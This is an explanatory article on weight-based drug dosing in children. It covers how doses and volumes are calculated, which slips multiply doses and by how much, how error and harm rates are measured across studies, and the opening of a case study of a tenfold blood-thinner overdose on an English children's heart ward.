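# Weight-based drug dosing in children: calculation errors, alerts, human review and the testing of AI prescribing tools

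## How a child's dose is calculated and how a slip changes it

Weight-based dosing sets a drug dose in proportion to body weight, usually in milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg). Doctors prescribe most children's medicines this way, whereas adults mostly get standard doses, such as 1 g of paracetamol or 400 mg of ibuprofen. A children's hospital may treat both a premature baby of under 1 kg and a teenager of 50 kg, and no standard dose would suit both. According to *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013), the prescriber has to calculate an individual dose for any child under 40 kg.

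Each prescription therefore requires a calculation, with several numbers and units that people can get wrong. Hospitals guard against errors with prescribing software, dose limits that trigger warnings, pharmacists' reviews and second checks by nurses. AI tools that calculate, check or draft prescriptions are the newest addition. Evaluations of these safeguards need to distinguish dosing errors, which are wrong doses, from adverse drug events, which are harms caused by a drug, with or without an error. Many wrong doses cause no injury, so a fall in errors does not by itself show whether harm also fell.

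### From the scales to the syringe

*Advancing Pediatric Dose Scaling* (Kudgus Lokken, Illamola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates ordinary mg/kg dosing with the example of an 8-year-old who weighs 25 kg and needs paracetamol (acetaminophen) at 15 mg/kg per dose.

A nurse weighs the child and records 25 kg. The prescriber looks up the dose per kilogram, 15 mg/kg, and multiplies it by the weight to get 375 mg. The prescriber then checks this against the adult dose of 1,000 mg, because a child should not normally get more than an adult would. The calculated dose is below that limit, so it needs no reduction. At 15 mg/kg, a child would reach the limit at about 67 kg.

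Some references give the amount for a whole day instead, so the prescriber has to divide it by the number of doses. The same treatment would then be listed as 60 mg/kg a day in four doses. For a 25 kg child, that is 25 × 60 = 1,500 mg a day, and 1,500 ÷ 4 = 375 mg a dose, as before.

A dose calculated in mg/kg rarely comes to a whole tablet, and many children under 6 cannot swallow tablets anyway, as *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients* explains, so the dose is usually given as a liquid. Someone must then convert milligrams to millilitres, and the result depends on the concentration in the bottle. Barts Health NHS Trust's *Guidelines for treating acute pain in paediatric in-patients* list two paracetamol suspensions, one with 250 mg in every 5 mL and one with 120 mg in every 5 mL. The child needs 7.5 mL of the first or 15.6 mL of the second. The bottle is shaken before the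 dose is drawn up and given, because the drug in a suspension can settle, and poor shaking makes doses uneven.

The whole calculation fits on two lines:

single dose = weight × daily dose per kg ÷ doses per day, up to the adult maximum

volume = single dose ÷ concentration

For the 8-year-old, 25 × 60 ÷ 4 = 375 mg, and 375 ÷ 50 mg/mL = 7.5 mL.

Looking up the dose is often harder than this example suggests, because one drug can have many correct doses. *Using a computerized provider order entry system to meet the unique prescribing needs* (Ferranti, Horvath and colleagues, 2011) describes how Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built children's doses into its electronic prescribing system, the software doctors use to order drugs. By July 2009 the team had written more than 2,300 dosing rules for 375 drugs. Under the team's rules, the dose of ampicillin, an antibiotic, depends on the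 illness, the ward, and the child's age and weight. A baby with meningitis on the newborn unit gets 100 mg/kg every eight hours in the first week of life and 75 mg/kg every six hours after that, so the daily total stays at 300 mg/kg. Some of the rules for larger children switch from 75 mg/kg to a flat 2 g at 27 kg, the weight at which 75 mg/kg comes to almost exactly 2 g.

The result usually also needs rounding to a volume that a syringe can measure or a piece of tablet that a parent can break off. Injections may also need diluting when the manufacturer's solution is too strong to measure a small child's dose accurately. At very small volumes, the equipment adds error. Some syringes have dead space, which holds a little fluid after the plunger reaches the end. EMA's *Guideline on pharmaceutical development of medicines for paediatric use*, the European regulator's advice to manufacturers,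 warns that dead space matters more as the volume shrinks, and that someone who wrongly flushes the leftover fluid through may give the child an overdose large enough to matter.

### What body weight leaves out

Weight-based dosing uses a child's weight as a proxy for the volume of distribution and clearance. The volume of distribution is a measure of how widely a drug spreads through the body. Clearance is the volume of blood plasma that the liver, kidneys and other organs free of the drug in a given time. Hernández-Gago, Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pharmacokinetics and Childhood Obesity* that the volume of distribution mainly determines the loading dose, a large first dose that raises the blood level quickly, while clearance determines the maintenance doses that keep it there.

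Clearance rises with weight, but more slowly than weight does. The standard formula, which Kudgus Lokken and colleagues set out, is:

clearance = adult clearance × (weight ÷ 70)^0.75

For a 7 kg child, the bracketed term is 0.1, and 0.1 to the power 0.75 is about 0.18. So on size alone, a child with a tenth of an adult's weight has nearly a fifth of an adult's clearance. MSD Manuals' *Overview of drug treatment in children* warns against assuming that a 7 kg child needs a tenth of the dose for a 70 kg adult. Published children's doses account for much of this difference by changing the mg/kg figure with age, so a prescriber who uses the right line of the right table does not need the formula.

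Newborns break the formula in the other direction, because their organs are immature as well as small. Kudgus Lokken and colleagues compare the kidney filtration that body size predicts at birth with the filtration that doctors measure. Adjusted for body surface, the prediction is about 105 to 110 mL a minute and the measurement about 20, so size alone overstates a newborn's kidneys roughly fivefold. Pharmacologists correct for this with a maturation term:

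fraction of mature function = age^3.4 ÷ (47.7^3.4 + age^3.4)

Age here is counted in weeks from the mother's last period before the pregnancy. A baby born at 40 weeks has about 35% of mature kidney filtration for its size, reaches half about eight weeks later and approaches the adult level by the age of one or two. Liver enzymes mature at their own rates, so no single correction works for every drug.

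In children with obesity, weight rises faster than the body's capacity to handle drugs. About three-quarters of the excess weight is fat, which absorbs some drugs but very little of others. Hernández-Gago and colleagues note that a dose based on total weight can exceed an adult's dose, while one based on "ideal" weight can be too low to work. There is little evidence for choosing between them. One review they cite looked for dosing information on 70 drugs commonly used in children with obesity and found it for 16. Barts Health tells staff to use ideal body weight in its pain guideline. Using the wrong kind of weight can cause harm. *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) reproduces a case from Pennsylvania's error-reporting system in which a patient was given the antiviral aciclovir based on actual weight, when the specialists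 wanted ideal weight, and went into kidney failure.

A dose based on weight alone doesn't account for organ failure. A 20 kg child whose kidneys have stopped working still weighs 20 kg, but a drug cleared by the kidneys will build up at a dose that was right the week before. Retained fluid makes the problem worse by adding weight that is unrelated to how the body handles the drug. For these reasons, the Duke system stores a "dosing weight" separately from the actual weight and prompts the prescriber about kidney impairment before giving a dose for a drug that can damage the kidneys.

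### Common slips and their factors

Because the calculation is a series of multiplications and divisions, a slip at any step multiplies the final dose by a fixed factor, whatever the child weighs. The pharmacist Timothy Lesar's list of where such slips arise, reproduced in Medical Algorithms' *Dose calculation formulas*, includes confusion between daily and divided doses, misplaced decimal points, and mistakes in the units of body weight or of the drug. The table applies the common slips to the 8-year-old who should get 375 mg of paracetamol.

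| Slip | Factor | What 375 mg becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in pounds entered as kilograms | 2.2 | about 825 mg |
| Volume for the weaker suspension drawn from the stronger one | 2.1 | about 780 mg |
| Whole day's amount given as each single dose | 2 to 4, the number of doses a day | 1,500 mg, at four doses a day |
| Decimal point one place out | 10, or one-tenth | 3,750 mg, or 37.5 mg |
| Unit one step out (milligrams for micrograms, grams for milligrams) | 1,000 | 375 g, or 7.5 litres of suspension |

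Two slips in one prescription multiply each other. Pounds for kilograms together with a daily amount given three times a day makes 6.6.

The adult ceiling of 1,000 mg would catch all the overdoses in the table except the first two, which are below it and could pass as doses for a bigger child. The ceiling is nearly useless for a small baby. At the same 15 mg/kg, a 5 kg infant should get 75 mg, so even a tenfold overdose would be only 750 mg, which is still below the ceiling.

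The size of a concentration error depends on how much the available products differ in strength. Paracetamol drops can be five times as strong as the syrup, according to *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children*, so a parent who measures drops by the syrup instructions can give a fivefold overdose. The same article describes a tenfold difference for adrenaline, which comes as 1:1,000 for injection into muscle and 1:10,000 for injection into a vein. The volumes are 0.01 mL/kg of the first and 0.1 mL/kg of the second, which contain the same amount of drug. Someone who uses the larger volume of the stronger solution during a resuscitation injects ten times the intended dose into a vein.

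A faulty scale or a poor guess can make a recorded weight wrong by any amount. One child in the Pennsylvania reports weighed 21.7 kg on a bed in the emergency department and 39.8 kg on the ward, where staff checked three times. The mother had said at the outset that the first figure looked wrong. Until the ward corrected it, staff based the child's antibiotic doses on little more than half the true weight.

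Pounds and kilograms were confused in 300 of the 1,291 weight-related reports that Bailey and colleagues analysed. Bokser describes an example of this error for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Parents brought a 17-month-old girl to an emergency department with an infection around the eye. She weighed 25 pounds, or 11.3 kg, but the triage nurse typed 25 into a field for kilograms. The doctors prescribed the antibiotic clindamycin, 225 mg three times a day, and sent her home after the first dose. The next evening her mother, a medical student, noticed the wrong weight on the discharge papers and rang the department. The resident on duty recalculated the dose and cut it to 113 mg. By then the girl had taken four of the larger doses. She had mild diarrhoea, which passed, and the infection cleared.

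The error was in the recorded weight, not the arithmetic. Bokser suspects that the clinicians trusted the computer's calculation without checking the weight it used. Typing "25 kg" themselves might have made them look again at the toddler. Growth charts would have shown that the weight was implausible, since only about 2% of girls that age weigh more than 12.9 kg. The pharmacy didn't catch the error either, because it would probably have received the same wrong weight from the same system.

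The case also contains a second, much smaller deviation. The wrong weight was 2.2 times the right one, but the wrong dose was only 2.0 times the right one. The corrected dose of 113 mg is 10 mg/kg. At that rate, a child who really weighed 25 kg would get 250 mg, but the prescription was for 225 mg, which is 10% less. Bokser does not explain the gap, but rounding to a convenient amount is the most likely reason. If so, the prescription combined a 120% deviation from one wrong unit with a 10% deviation that nobody would call a mistake.

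### Small slips and small errors

Ferranti and colleagues repeat a common saying that small miscalculations can do serious damage in children because they have little physiological reserve. Yet their own system rounds most doses to a practical amount within 10% of the calculated one, and within 5% for drugs that need tighter control, such as narcotics, sedatives and steroids. These positions are compatible because "small" can describe either the slip or the resulting error in the dose. A dose a few per cent away from the intended one is mostly part of normal practice, but a slip as small as one wrong keystroke often produces an enormous error.

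In another of the Pennsylvania reports, a premature baby weighing 0.58 kg needed potassium at 1 milliequivalent per kilogram. A nurse mistakenly changed the baby's weight in the record to 6 kg and corrected it within the same minute. But the pharmacy had already picked up the wrong weight, and it sent 6 milliequivalents, about ten times the intended dose. The baby's heart slowed during the injection, and the team successfully resuscitated the baby.

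The best evidence on how small a dosing deviation clinicians count as an error comes from intensive care. In *A modified Delphi to define drug dosing errors in pediatric critical care*, Roumeliotis, Pullenayegum and colleagues (2020) surveyed 44 experienced doctors, pharmacists and nurses in Canadian children's units over three anonymous rounds, showing them the group's answers between rounds. For most drugs and situations, the panel agreed that a dose was an error if it was more than 10% outside the recommended range. Earlier studies had used 10%, 20% or 25%, which is one reason their error counts are hard to compare. The panel also counted an overdose caught before it reached the child as a definite error, so its definition does not depend on harm.

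The 10% line is based on opinion rather than patient outcomes. It is also measured from the edge of a dose range, which can itself be wide. For morphine in newborns, ANMF's *Morphine Intravenous* (2026), from a formulary for newborn units, gives a single dose of 50 micrograms/kg with a recommended maximum of 100, and infusions of 5 to 40 micrograms/kg an hour. A 5% difference is very small compared with that eightfold range of infusion rates. Children also differ in how they handle identical doses. Kudgus Lokken and colleagues report that the computer models drug developers use to choose children's doses are generally considered accurate enough if they predict blood levels to within a factor of 1.5 to 2. There is little direct evidence on whether rounding does harm. In *Dose rounding of trastuzumab deruxtecan in Chinese patients*, a 2026 study of 141 people on a cancer drug, side effects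 were similar whether doctors had rounded the dose up or down by no more than 10% or left it unchanged. The study was not done in children, and its groups of 43 to 55 patients were too small to detect a modest difference.

Some drugs leave much less room for error because they have a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that the gap between an effective amount and a toxic one is small. US regulations, quoted in *Narrow Therapeutic Index drugs*, count the gap as narrow if the lowest toxic blood level is less than twice the lowest effective one, or if the median lethal dose is less than twice the median effective dose. Even a 10% difference can matter for these drugs. European regulators normally let a generic copy differ from the original by more, but for narrow-index drugs they require it to deliver 90% to 111% as much drug into the blood as the original, according to GaBI Online's *What is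 the meaning of a narrow therapeutic index*. Entering a child's weight in pounds as if it were kilograms multiplies the dose by 2.2, which can be enough to turn an effective dose into a toxic one.

How much a deviation matters depends on the patient as well as the drug. The Canadian panel set its strictest limit for heparin, a blood thinner, in a child who had already bled on it, counting a dose 1% above the range as an error. (The lowest answer on the questionnaire was "1–10%", so the figure effectively means any excess.) For ampicillin in a stable child, more than half of the panel would have allowed an overdose of up to 20%. For opioids and sedatives in children whose kidneys had failed, the limit was 10% around a range the prescriber had already adjusted for the kidneys. A modest deviation therefore deserves attention with blood thinners, opioids, sedatives and narrow-index drugs, and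 more attention when the child has failing organs or has reacted badly before. For a routine antibiotic or a dose of paracetamol in an otherwise healthy child, a deviation of 5% to 10% is mostly rounding.

The same weight error can do much more harm with one drug than with another. In two cases, a weight in pounds was recorded as kilograms, which made the doses 2.2 times too high. The toddler on clindamycin got four of these doses and had mild diarrhoea. In the Pennsylvania reports, a patient who came in after a seizure weighed 55.7 pounds (25.3 kg), but the record had 55.7 kg. The loading dose of phenobarbital, a sedating drug for epilepsy, was 20 mg/kg, so staff gave 1,100 mg instead of 505 mg. The patient's blood level rose above 50 micrograms/mL, when the normal range stops at 40. The patient became hard to rouse and needed a breathing tube, a ventilator and transfer to another hospital.

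### Why a tenfold dose can look normal

A nurse who has given paracetamol to adults a thousand times would question an order for 10 g. Staff on a children's ward have no standard dose to compare an order with, because the correct dose of a drug may be 50 mg for one child and 500 mg for another. Daniel Hawcutt, a consultant in children's clinical pharmacology in Liverpool, says in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Fatal mistakes* that with individual doses "you can't have that sort of intuitive feel" for the right amount.

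A nurse may not notice a tenfold overdose from the size of the syringe or ampoule either. NHS Scotland (2022) gives the intravenous morphine dose for pain between 1 and 6 months of age as 100 micrograms/kg, so a 5 kg baby should get 500 micrograms, or 0.5 mg. Morphine commonly comes at 10 mg/mL, and at that strength the correct volume is 0.05 mL. Ten times the dose is 5 mg, or 0.5 mL, which still fits in a 1 mL syringe and uses only half of a 1 mL ampoule.

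The figure "5 mg" also looks normal. Perth Children's Hospital allows 0.1 to 0.2 mg/kg of morphine by injection under the skin from the age of one, up to a maximum of 5 to 10 mg. A 50 kg teenager would properly get 5 mg this way, though the route differs from the baby's. A nurse who made the same tenfold mistake with an adult who needs 10 mg would have to open ten ampoules to collect 100 mg, and would probably wonder why. A thousandfold slip tends to be noticed for the same reason, even in a baby, since 500 mg would take fifty ampoules.

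A nurse cannot tell from the volume alone whether a dose is right, because the volume depends on the dilution. A 3 kg newborn on 50 micrograms/kg of morphine needs 150 micrograms. That is 0.03 mL from a 5 mg/mL ampoule. From a ready-diluted infusion, it is 1.25 mL at 120 micrograms/mL or 7.5 mL at 20 micrograms/mL, going by the strengths in ANMF's *Morphine Intravenous* (2025). The formulary suggests the strongest solution for a baby of that size but lets clinicians choose another.

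A missed dilution can put a tenfold overdose in a syringe that looks the same as the correct one. An earlier morphine guideline from NHS Scotland (2017) starts from a 1 mg/mL solution and tells staff to dilute it tenfold for doses below 100 micrograms, by mixing 1 mL with 9 mL of saline. A 1.5 kg baby on 50 micrograms/kg needs 75 micrograms, which is 0.75 mL of the diluted solution. If someone forgets to dilute it or picks up the wrong syringe, 0.75 mL contains 750 micrograms. The volume still matches the chart, and both liquids are clear. EMA's guideline tells manufacturers that a child's dose must not require successive dilutions, because people make mistakes in them.

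A misplaced decimal point can cause the same error in an infusion pump's setting, where it is hard to notice. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* examines 21 error reports from a newborn intensive care unit and attributes six to decimal slips, five of which made the drug run ten times too fast. In one case, noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, was ordered at 0.03 mL an hour but the pump was set to 0.3 mL an hour, and at both rates the plunger moves too slowly for anyone to see.

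Limiting how much drug a single container holds could restore a physical cue. *Making Medicines Baby Size* recommends that an injection container hold no more than ten times the dose for the smallest child who might get it. A nurse could still give a tenfold overdose from one container, but only by emptying it. By contrast, a 10 mg ampoule of morphine holds about 67 doses for the 3 kg newborn.

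## How often dosing errors happen and how often they harm

Published studies have estimated that anywhere from about 1 in 200 to 2 in 3 hospital prescriptions for children contain an error. Much of the variation comes from how researchers looked for errors and what they counted as one. Few of these studies measured harm, which is much rarer than error.

### Counts from 1987 to 2026

The early figures came from hospital pharmacists, who review doctors' orders before the pharmacy sends out the drug. *Medication error prevention by clinical pharmacists in two children's hospitals* (Folli, Poole and colleagues, 1987) reports that pharmacists found 281 faulty orders at one hospital and 198 at the other over six months. The rates were 4.9 and 4.5 per 1,000 orders, which implies about 100,000 orders in all. The most common fault was a wrong dose, usually an overdose. Doctors with the least training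 had the highest error rate, but every group made errors.

The rate of about 0.5% is a minimum, because the pharmacists could not log errors they missed or errors nurses made after the drug left the pharmacy.

In 1999, Rainu Kaushal and colleagues searched more widely at two Boston teaching hospitals where doctors still wrote orders by hand. Over six weeks, they collected staff reports and read the order sheets, administration records and charts of 1,120 children. They found errors in 5.7% of orders, according to AHRQ, which supported the study. That is about twelve times the rate in the pharmacists' logs. Relias Media's *On-floor pharmacists may reduce pediatric ADEs* gives the counts from the 2001 paper as 616 errors in 10,778 orders, 115 potential adverse drug events and 26 actual ones. Reviewers judged five of the 26 preventable. The other 21 came from drugs that staff had prescribed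 and given without error.

Kaushal told Contemporary Pediatrics that a potential adverse drug event is an error that could have harmed a child but did not, because someone caught it in time or the child tolerated it. Kaushal's team rated 18 of the 115 potential events as possibly life-threatening, 52 as serious and 45 as significant. About a third involved a wrong dose, and 79% began with the doctor's order. These events were three times as common as in an earlier study of adults. Newborns were at the highest risk, whereas Folli and colleagues had found the lowest rate of faulty orders among newborns.

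*The incidence and nature of prescribing and medication administration errors* (Ghaleb, Barber and colleagues, 2010) covers five hospitals in the London area, none of which had electronic records. The researchers reviewed drug charts on 11 wards and found 391 errors in 2,955 orders, or 13.2%. On 10 wards they also watched nurses prepare and give drugs, and saw errors in 19.1% of doses. Most of the nurses' errors were in preparing the drug, and the next most common was running an intravenous drug at the wrong rate.

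The 13.2% includes prescribing errors other than wrong doses. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, incomplete prescriptions were the most common error, followed by the use of abbreviations and then wrong doses. Error rates varied greatly between wards.

The widest survey so far is *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, August 2026), which combined 61 studies from 29 countries and regions. It estimates that 28% of prescriptions and 32% of administered doses involve an error, and that 54% of children in hospital experience at least one.

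The error rates behind these averages vary widely between studies. Prescribing error rates ranged from 0.54% on a general ward in the United States to 65.6% in a newborn intensive care unit in India. Error rates for administered doses ranged from 3.2% to 89.9%. About 99% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance.

The 28% is also an average across studies. When results vary this much between studies, the standard method of combining them gives a small study almost as much weight as a large one. Adding up the raw counts that Chen and colleagues list gives 35,016 faulty prescriptions out of 247,056, or 14%. Neither figure predicts the rate on a particular hospital's wards, and neither is a rate of dosing errors alone, because the review pooled mistakes of every kind.

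The Boston study found that medication errors were about as common in children as in adults, but errors with the potential to harm were three times as common in children. Chen and colleagues cite the study as one of two sources for the broader claim that children are up to three times as likely as adults to experience medication errors.

Their comparison of drug routes is more useful for weight-based dosing. In four studies, the odds of an error were nearly seven times higher for intravenous drugs than for oral drugs. Injections involve more of the steps at which a calculation can go wrong, such as diluting the drug and setting the rate. Children on several drugs also had about twice the odds of an error, but that could simply be because each drug is another opportunity for one.

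UK figures are lower. *Mapping the prevalence and nature of drug related problems among hospitalised children*, a review of UK research up to April 2019, gives a median prescribing error rate of 6.5% across 16 studies. The reviewers found no UK study that specifically reported how common adverse drug events were.

### Why the counts differ

Voluntary incident reports give the lowest counts, because someone has to notice the error and decide to report it. The US National Academies list time pressure, fear of punishment and the lack of obvious benefit as reasons why staff don't report errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a comparison at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where independent reviewers found 1,000 errors for every one that staff had reported. Chen and colleagues excluded studies that relied on voluntary reports alone, because such reports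 may miss so many errors.

Chart review finds errors that leave a written trace. A reviewer can spot a tenfold overdose on a drug chart, but cannot see that a nurse drew up 0.5 mL instead of 0.05 mL, which an observer at the bedside can. In a large comparison cited by the National Academies, direct observation found more errors than chart review or incident reports did. However, observers are expensive, so they usually cover short periods, and nurses may take more care when watched.

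Studies also differ on where potentially harmful errors start. In Boston, most potential adverse drug events began with the order. *Prevention of pediatric medication errors by hospital pharmacists* describes another teaching hospital with a similar overall error rate, where half of the potentially harmful errors occurred when staff gave the drug. A safeguard that checks only orders would look much more valuable on the Boston figures than on the other hospital's.

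Reported error rates also vary because studies define errors differently. The National Academies found that many studies did not say clearly what they counted as an error, and that definitions varied widely among those that did. The deviation that counts as a wrong dose has ranged from 10% to 25%. Some studies count a missing signature or an unclear abbreviation, while others count only mistakes that could affect treatment. The prescribing error rates that Chen and colleagues compiled for children's intensive care units include 1.6% in Israel, 13.4% in Switzerland, 39.1% in the United States and 56.0% in Saudi Arabia. Differences in the quality of care are unlikely to explain this 35-fold gap.

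The same errors can look more or less common depending on the denominator. The 616 errors in Boston come to 5.7 per 100 orders but 55 per 100 admissions, because there was an average of about ten orders per admission. If doctors prescribed twice as many drugs with the same care, the rate per order would stay the same and the rate per admission would double. The share of children with at least one error has a different drawback, because a child with ten errors counts the same as a child with one.

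These differences make trends hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues found a pooled prescribing error rate of 18% for studies from 2000 to 2012 and 32% for studies from 2013 to 2025. Prescribing may have become worse, but researchers may also have become better at finding errors or used broader definitions. Similarly, if a hospital introduces a new safeguard along with a campaign to encourage incident reporting, reported errors may rise while real ones fall. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same method, definition and denominator throughout.

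### Tenfold errors

Tenfold errors are a small share of all errors, so averages across all errors are a poor guide to them. Doherty and Donnell (2012), in *Tenfold medication errors*, searched five years of voluntary incident reports at a children's hospital in Toronto. Of 6,643 reports involving drugs, 252 described a tenfold error. That is 0.062 per 100 patient-days, or about one for every 1,600 days children spent in the hospital.

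Morphine was the most frequently reported drug. Common causes were wrong calculations, badly written decimal points and confusion over zeros, and many errors involved paper orders, intravenous drugs or infusion pumps. Pharmacists intercepted nearly half the errors, but more than a third arose when staff gave the drug, after any pharmacist's review. Twenty-two reports, or 9%, described harm to a patient.

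*Incidence of paediatric 10-fold medication errors in Wales* (Tse and Tuthill, 2021) covers the whole country from July 2017 to June 2019. Paediatricians and hospital pharmacists reported any case in which a child under 16 got, or nearly got, at least ten times the right dose or at most a tenth of it. They reported 50 errors, or one for every 3,797 admissions. Of these, 43 were overdoses and seven were underdoses, and 33 involved children under 5.

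In 20 of the 50 Welsh cases, the child received some or all of the wrong dose. Five of those 20 children (25%) suffered temporary harm, including one who needed intensive care, and all five recovered. With only 20 cases, the true share harmed could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

The weak points seem to differ between the two studies. The Toronto reports often involved intravenous drugs, whereas 31 of the 50 Welsh errors involved drugs given by mouth or feeding tube. All ten of those that reached the child involved liquid drugs.

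The Toronto rate also looks much higher, although the denominators differ. The two rates would match only if the average Toronto patient had stayed less than half a day. A specialist hospital treats sicker children with more injections, which could explain part of the gap. The Toronto figures came from a hospital's own incident database, while the Welsh study relied on doctors and pharmacists to send in cases each month. Both counts are minimums because neither includes errors that nobody noticed or reported.

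A UK-wide study led by Charlotte King should give firmer figures. It will look at how often tenfold errors happen to children in hospital and what causes them, with surveillance due to start in November 2026. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health announced the study in *Tenfold (under and over) medication errors in children and young people*.

The main gain will be a larger sample. The UK has more than 12 million children under 16, so at the Welsh rate a year of surveillance would produce about 550 reports, including about 220 errors that reached a child. If a quarter of those caused harm, the range of uncertainty around that figure would narrow to about 19% to 31%. The study could also show whether the danger lies mainly in oral liquids, as in Wales, or in injections, as in Toronto. It will still depend on people noticing and reporting errors, so it cannot establish how many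 are missed.

### From orders to injuries

The Boston study is old, but it is unusual in following the same set of orders from errors to harm. The table shows how quickly the numbers fall. Its last column gives the number of orders a trial would need in each of two groups, one with a new safeguard and one without, to detect a halving of each outcome.

| Outcome | Number in 10,778 orders | Rate per 1,000 orders | Orders needed in each group |
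|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 616 | 57 | about 800 |
| Error that caused harm or could have | 120 | 11 | about 4,200 |
| Error that caused harm | 5 | 0.5 | about 101,000 |

About one error in five had the potential to harm, and about one in 120 did harm. A later review of 22 studies from 2000 to 2017, by Peter Gates and colleagues, found similar rates. According to Physician's Weekly (2018), the review found that 1.3% of medication errors on general children's wards and 1.5% in intensive care led to preventable harm, most of it minor. Rates of preventable events varied widely, from 0 to 17 per 1,000 patient-days on general wards and from 0 to 29 in intensive care.

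Dosing errors make up only part of the total in each row, and a safeguard that only checks doses can't affect the rest. In Boston, 34% of the potential adverse drug events (about 39 events, or fewer than four per 1,000 orders) involved a wrong dose.

### How large a study of harm must be

The sample sizes in the table come from a standard formula:

orders per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

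Here p₁ is the rate without the safeguard and p₂ the rate with it. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If the safeguard halves the rate of a rare event, the formula reduces to about 47 ÷ p₁, so an outcome that is ten times rarer needs a trial ten times larger.

One busy ward could supply 800 orders per group within weeks. To show that preventable harm had halved, each group would need about nine times as many orders as the whole Boston study. The Welsh doctors and pharmacists reported five children harmed by tenfold errors in about 190,000 admissions. At that rate, a trial to show that this harm had halved would need about 1.8 million admissions in each group, which is nearly 19 years of Welsh admissions.

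These figures are too low because the formula treats every order as independent. Hospitals introduce safeguards to whole wards at once, and children on the same ward share doctors, nurses and ward habits. Statisticians therefore multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of patients on each ward and r measures how alike those patients are. With 500 patients per ward and an r of 0.01, the trial needs to be about six times as large.

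The starting rate is uncertain too. With only five preventable injuries in Boston, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 6,600 orders to one in 920. A planner who guessed too high within that range could make the trial several times too small.

Counting all adverse drug events gives more events but does not solve the problem. Only five of the 26 in Boston were preventable, so a safeguard that eliminated every error would have cut the total by 19%, and detecting that cut would take about 160,000 orders per group. Counting every kind of medical harm dilutes the effect further. *Adverse events in hospitalized pediatric patients* (Stockwell, Landrigan and Toomey, 2018) reports that records from 16 hospitals showed no significant change in adverse events between 2007 and 2012. The total included infections, surgical complications and other harms, so a modest fall in drug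 injuries could have gone unnoticed.

A small trial in which no child comes to harm is weak evidence of safety. If no injuries occur in n orders, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For 1,000 orders, that upper limit is three per 1,000, more than six times the rate of preventable harm in Boston.

Most researchers therefore count errors and assume that harm will fall as errors do. This assumption holds only if the safeguard removes dangerous errors at least as well as trivial ones. Suppose a ward makes 100 errors, of which 60 are incomplete prescriptions and one is a tenfold overdose of morphine. Software that refuses incomplete prescriptions could remove 60% of the errors without preventing the overdose.

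Counting potentially harmful errors is a reasonable compromise because a trial would then need thousands of orders rather than hundreds of thousands. But the count depends on reviewers' opinions about what might have happened. Reviewers may judge errors more leniently if they know the orders came from the ward with the new safeguard, so they should rate each error without knowing which ward it came from.

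## Case study: a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner

In March 2020, nurses on a children's heart ward in England gave a four-year-old girl five doses of a blood thinner over one weekend, each ten times the intended amount. A pharmacist had approved the prescription, and several of the nurses had said that the dose looked high. *Weight-based medication errors in children* (2022) reconstructs the events from records and staff interviews. It is a report by the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which investigated safety incidents in England's health service without assigning blame.

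### A child at risk of both clots and bleeding

HSIB calls the girl Felicity. She was born with a complex heart condition and had a stroke after a heart procedure in October 2019. In February 2020 she came into hospital with fluid around her lung, a common complication of that procedure. Doctors operated again, for about 12 hours, and during the operation her heart stopped for 40 seconds and she bled heavily. Scans afterwards showed another stroke and bleeding in the brain. The bleeding spread while she was on the blood thinner heparin, so her doctors stopped the drug.

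On 10 March, a scan found a clot in her right leg. The usual treatment is a blood thinner, which could make a brain bleed worse. Her specialists weighed the two risks and agreed on dalteparin, a form of heparin injected under the skin, at 100 units/kg twice a day. This was the dose in the British National Formulary for Children (BNFC), the standard UK reference. One of them emailed the plan to the other doctors at 9.47 am on Friday 13 March. The plan included a blood test to check the drug's effect, but not until 9 am on Monday.

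### How 1,500 became 15,000

A junior doctor looked up the dose, multiplied 100 units/kg by Felicity's weight of 15.2 kg to get 1,520 units, and rounded it down to 1,500. This calculation was correct. He made the error when he entered the order, although AHRQ's short notice of the HSIB report refers to a "computation mistake".

The hospital had used its electronic prescribing system on adult wards for eight years. This was the only children's ward with the system, and had been using it for ten months. The software offered prescriptions with the dose already filled in, from a "quick list" for adults and a separate set of protocols for children. Dalteparin had no children's protocol, because the pharmacists could not set the system up to round doses that fell between two convenient amounts. The hospital expected doctors to pick a suitable product from a general list instead, but the one the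 pharmacists preferred for children was greyed out.

The doctor chose a 15,000-unit pre-filled syringe from the adult list, and the system put 15000 in the dose field. At 100 units/kg, that is the dose for someone who weighs 150 kg. He meant to change the figure to 1500 before confirming the order on the next screen. HSIB leaves open whether he forgot to change it or retyped it wrongly. He was working in a quiet spot without interruption.

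His plan would have been awkward even without the slip. He expected the nurses to give a tenth of the syringe's 0.6 mL, so they would have had to measure 0.06 mL.

The system had a calculator that multiplied a child's weight by the dose per kilogram. Nobody had entered Felicity's weight, so it would not have worked, and the doctor told HSIB that he had never heard of anyone using it. Even with her weight entered, it probably would not have prevented this error, because it would have produced the 1,520 units he already had, and he would still have had to replace the 15000 with that figure.

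A dose-range alert, which warns the prescriber when an order falls outside stored limits, would have been more useful. The software allowed hospitals to set such limits, but this hospital had set none for dalteparin. It told HSIB that setting limits was difficult because it first had to decide how staff should record weights in the system. Many clinicians didn't know that the warnings depended on the hospital's own settings, and assumed that the software would protect them from a wrong dose. HSIB found that staff at other hospitals could also enter potentially fatal test doses without a warning, although a pharmacist at one of them said that the system there would have blocked Felicity's order.

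Before finishing the order, the doctor typed "as per discussion with haematology" (the blood specialists) in a comment box. He often added such notes because nurses queried doses and might have no doctor on the ward to ask at night. The discussion had taken place, but it concerned a dose of 100 units/kg. If he had included that figure, anyone reading the order could have multiplied it by the child's weight to check the dose.

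### The pharmacy's approval

HSIB distinguishes verification (assessing whether a prescription is right) from checking (comparing the prepared drug with the prescription). The pharmacist's review was the pharmacy's only verification step.

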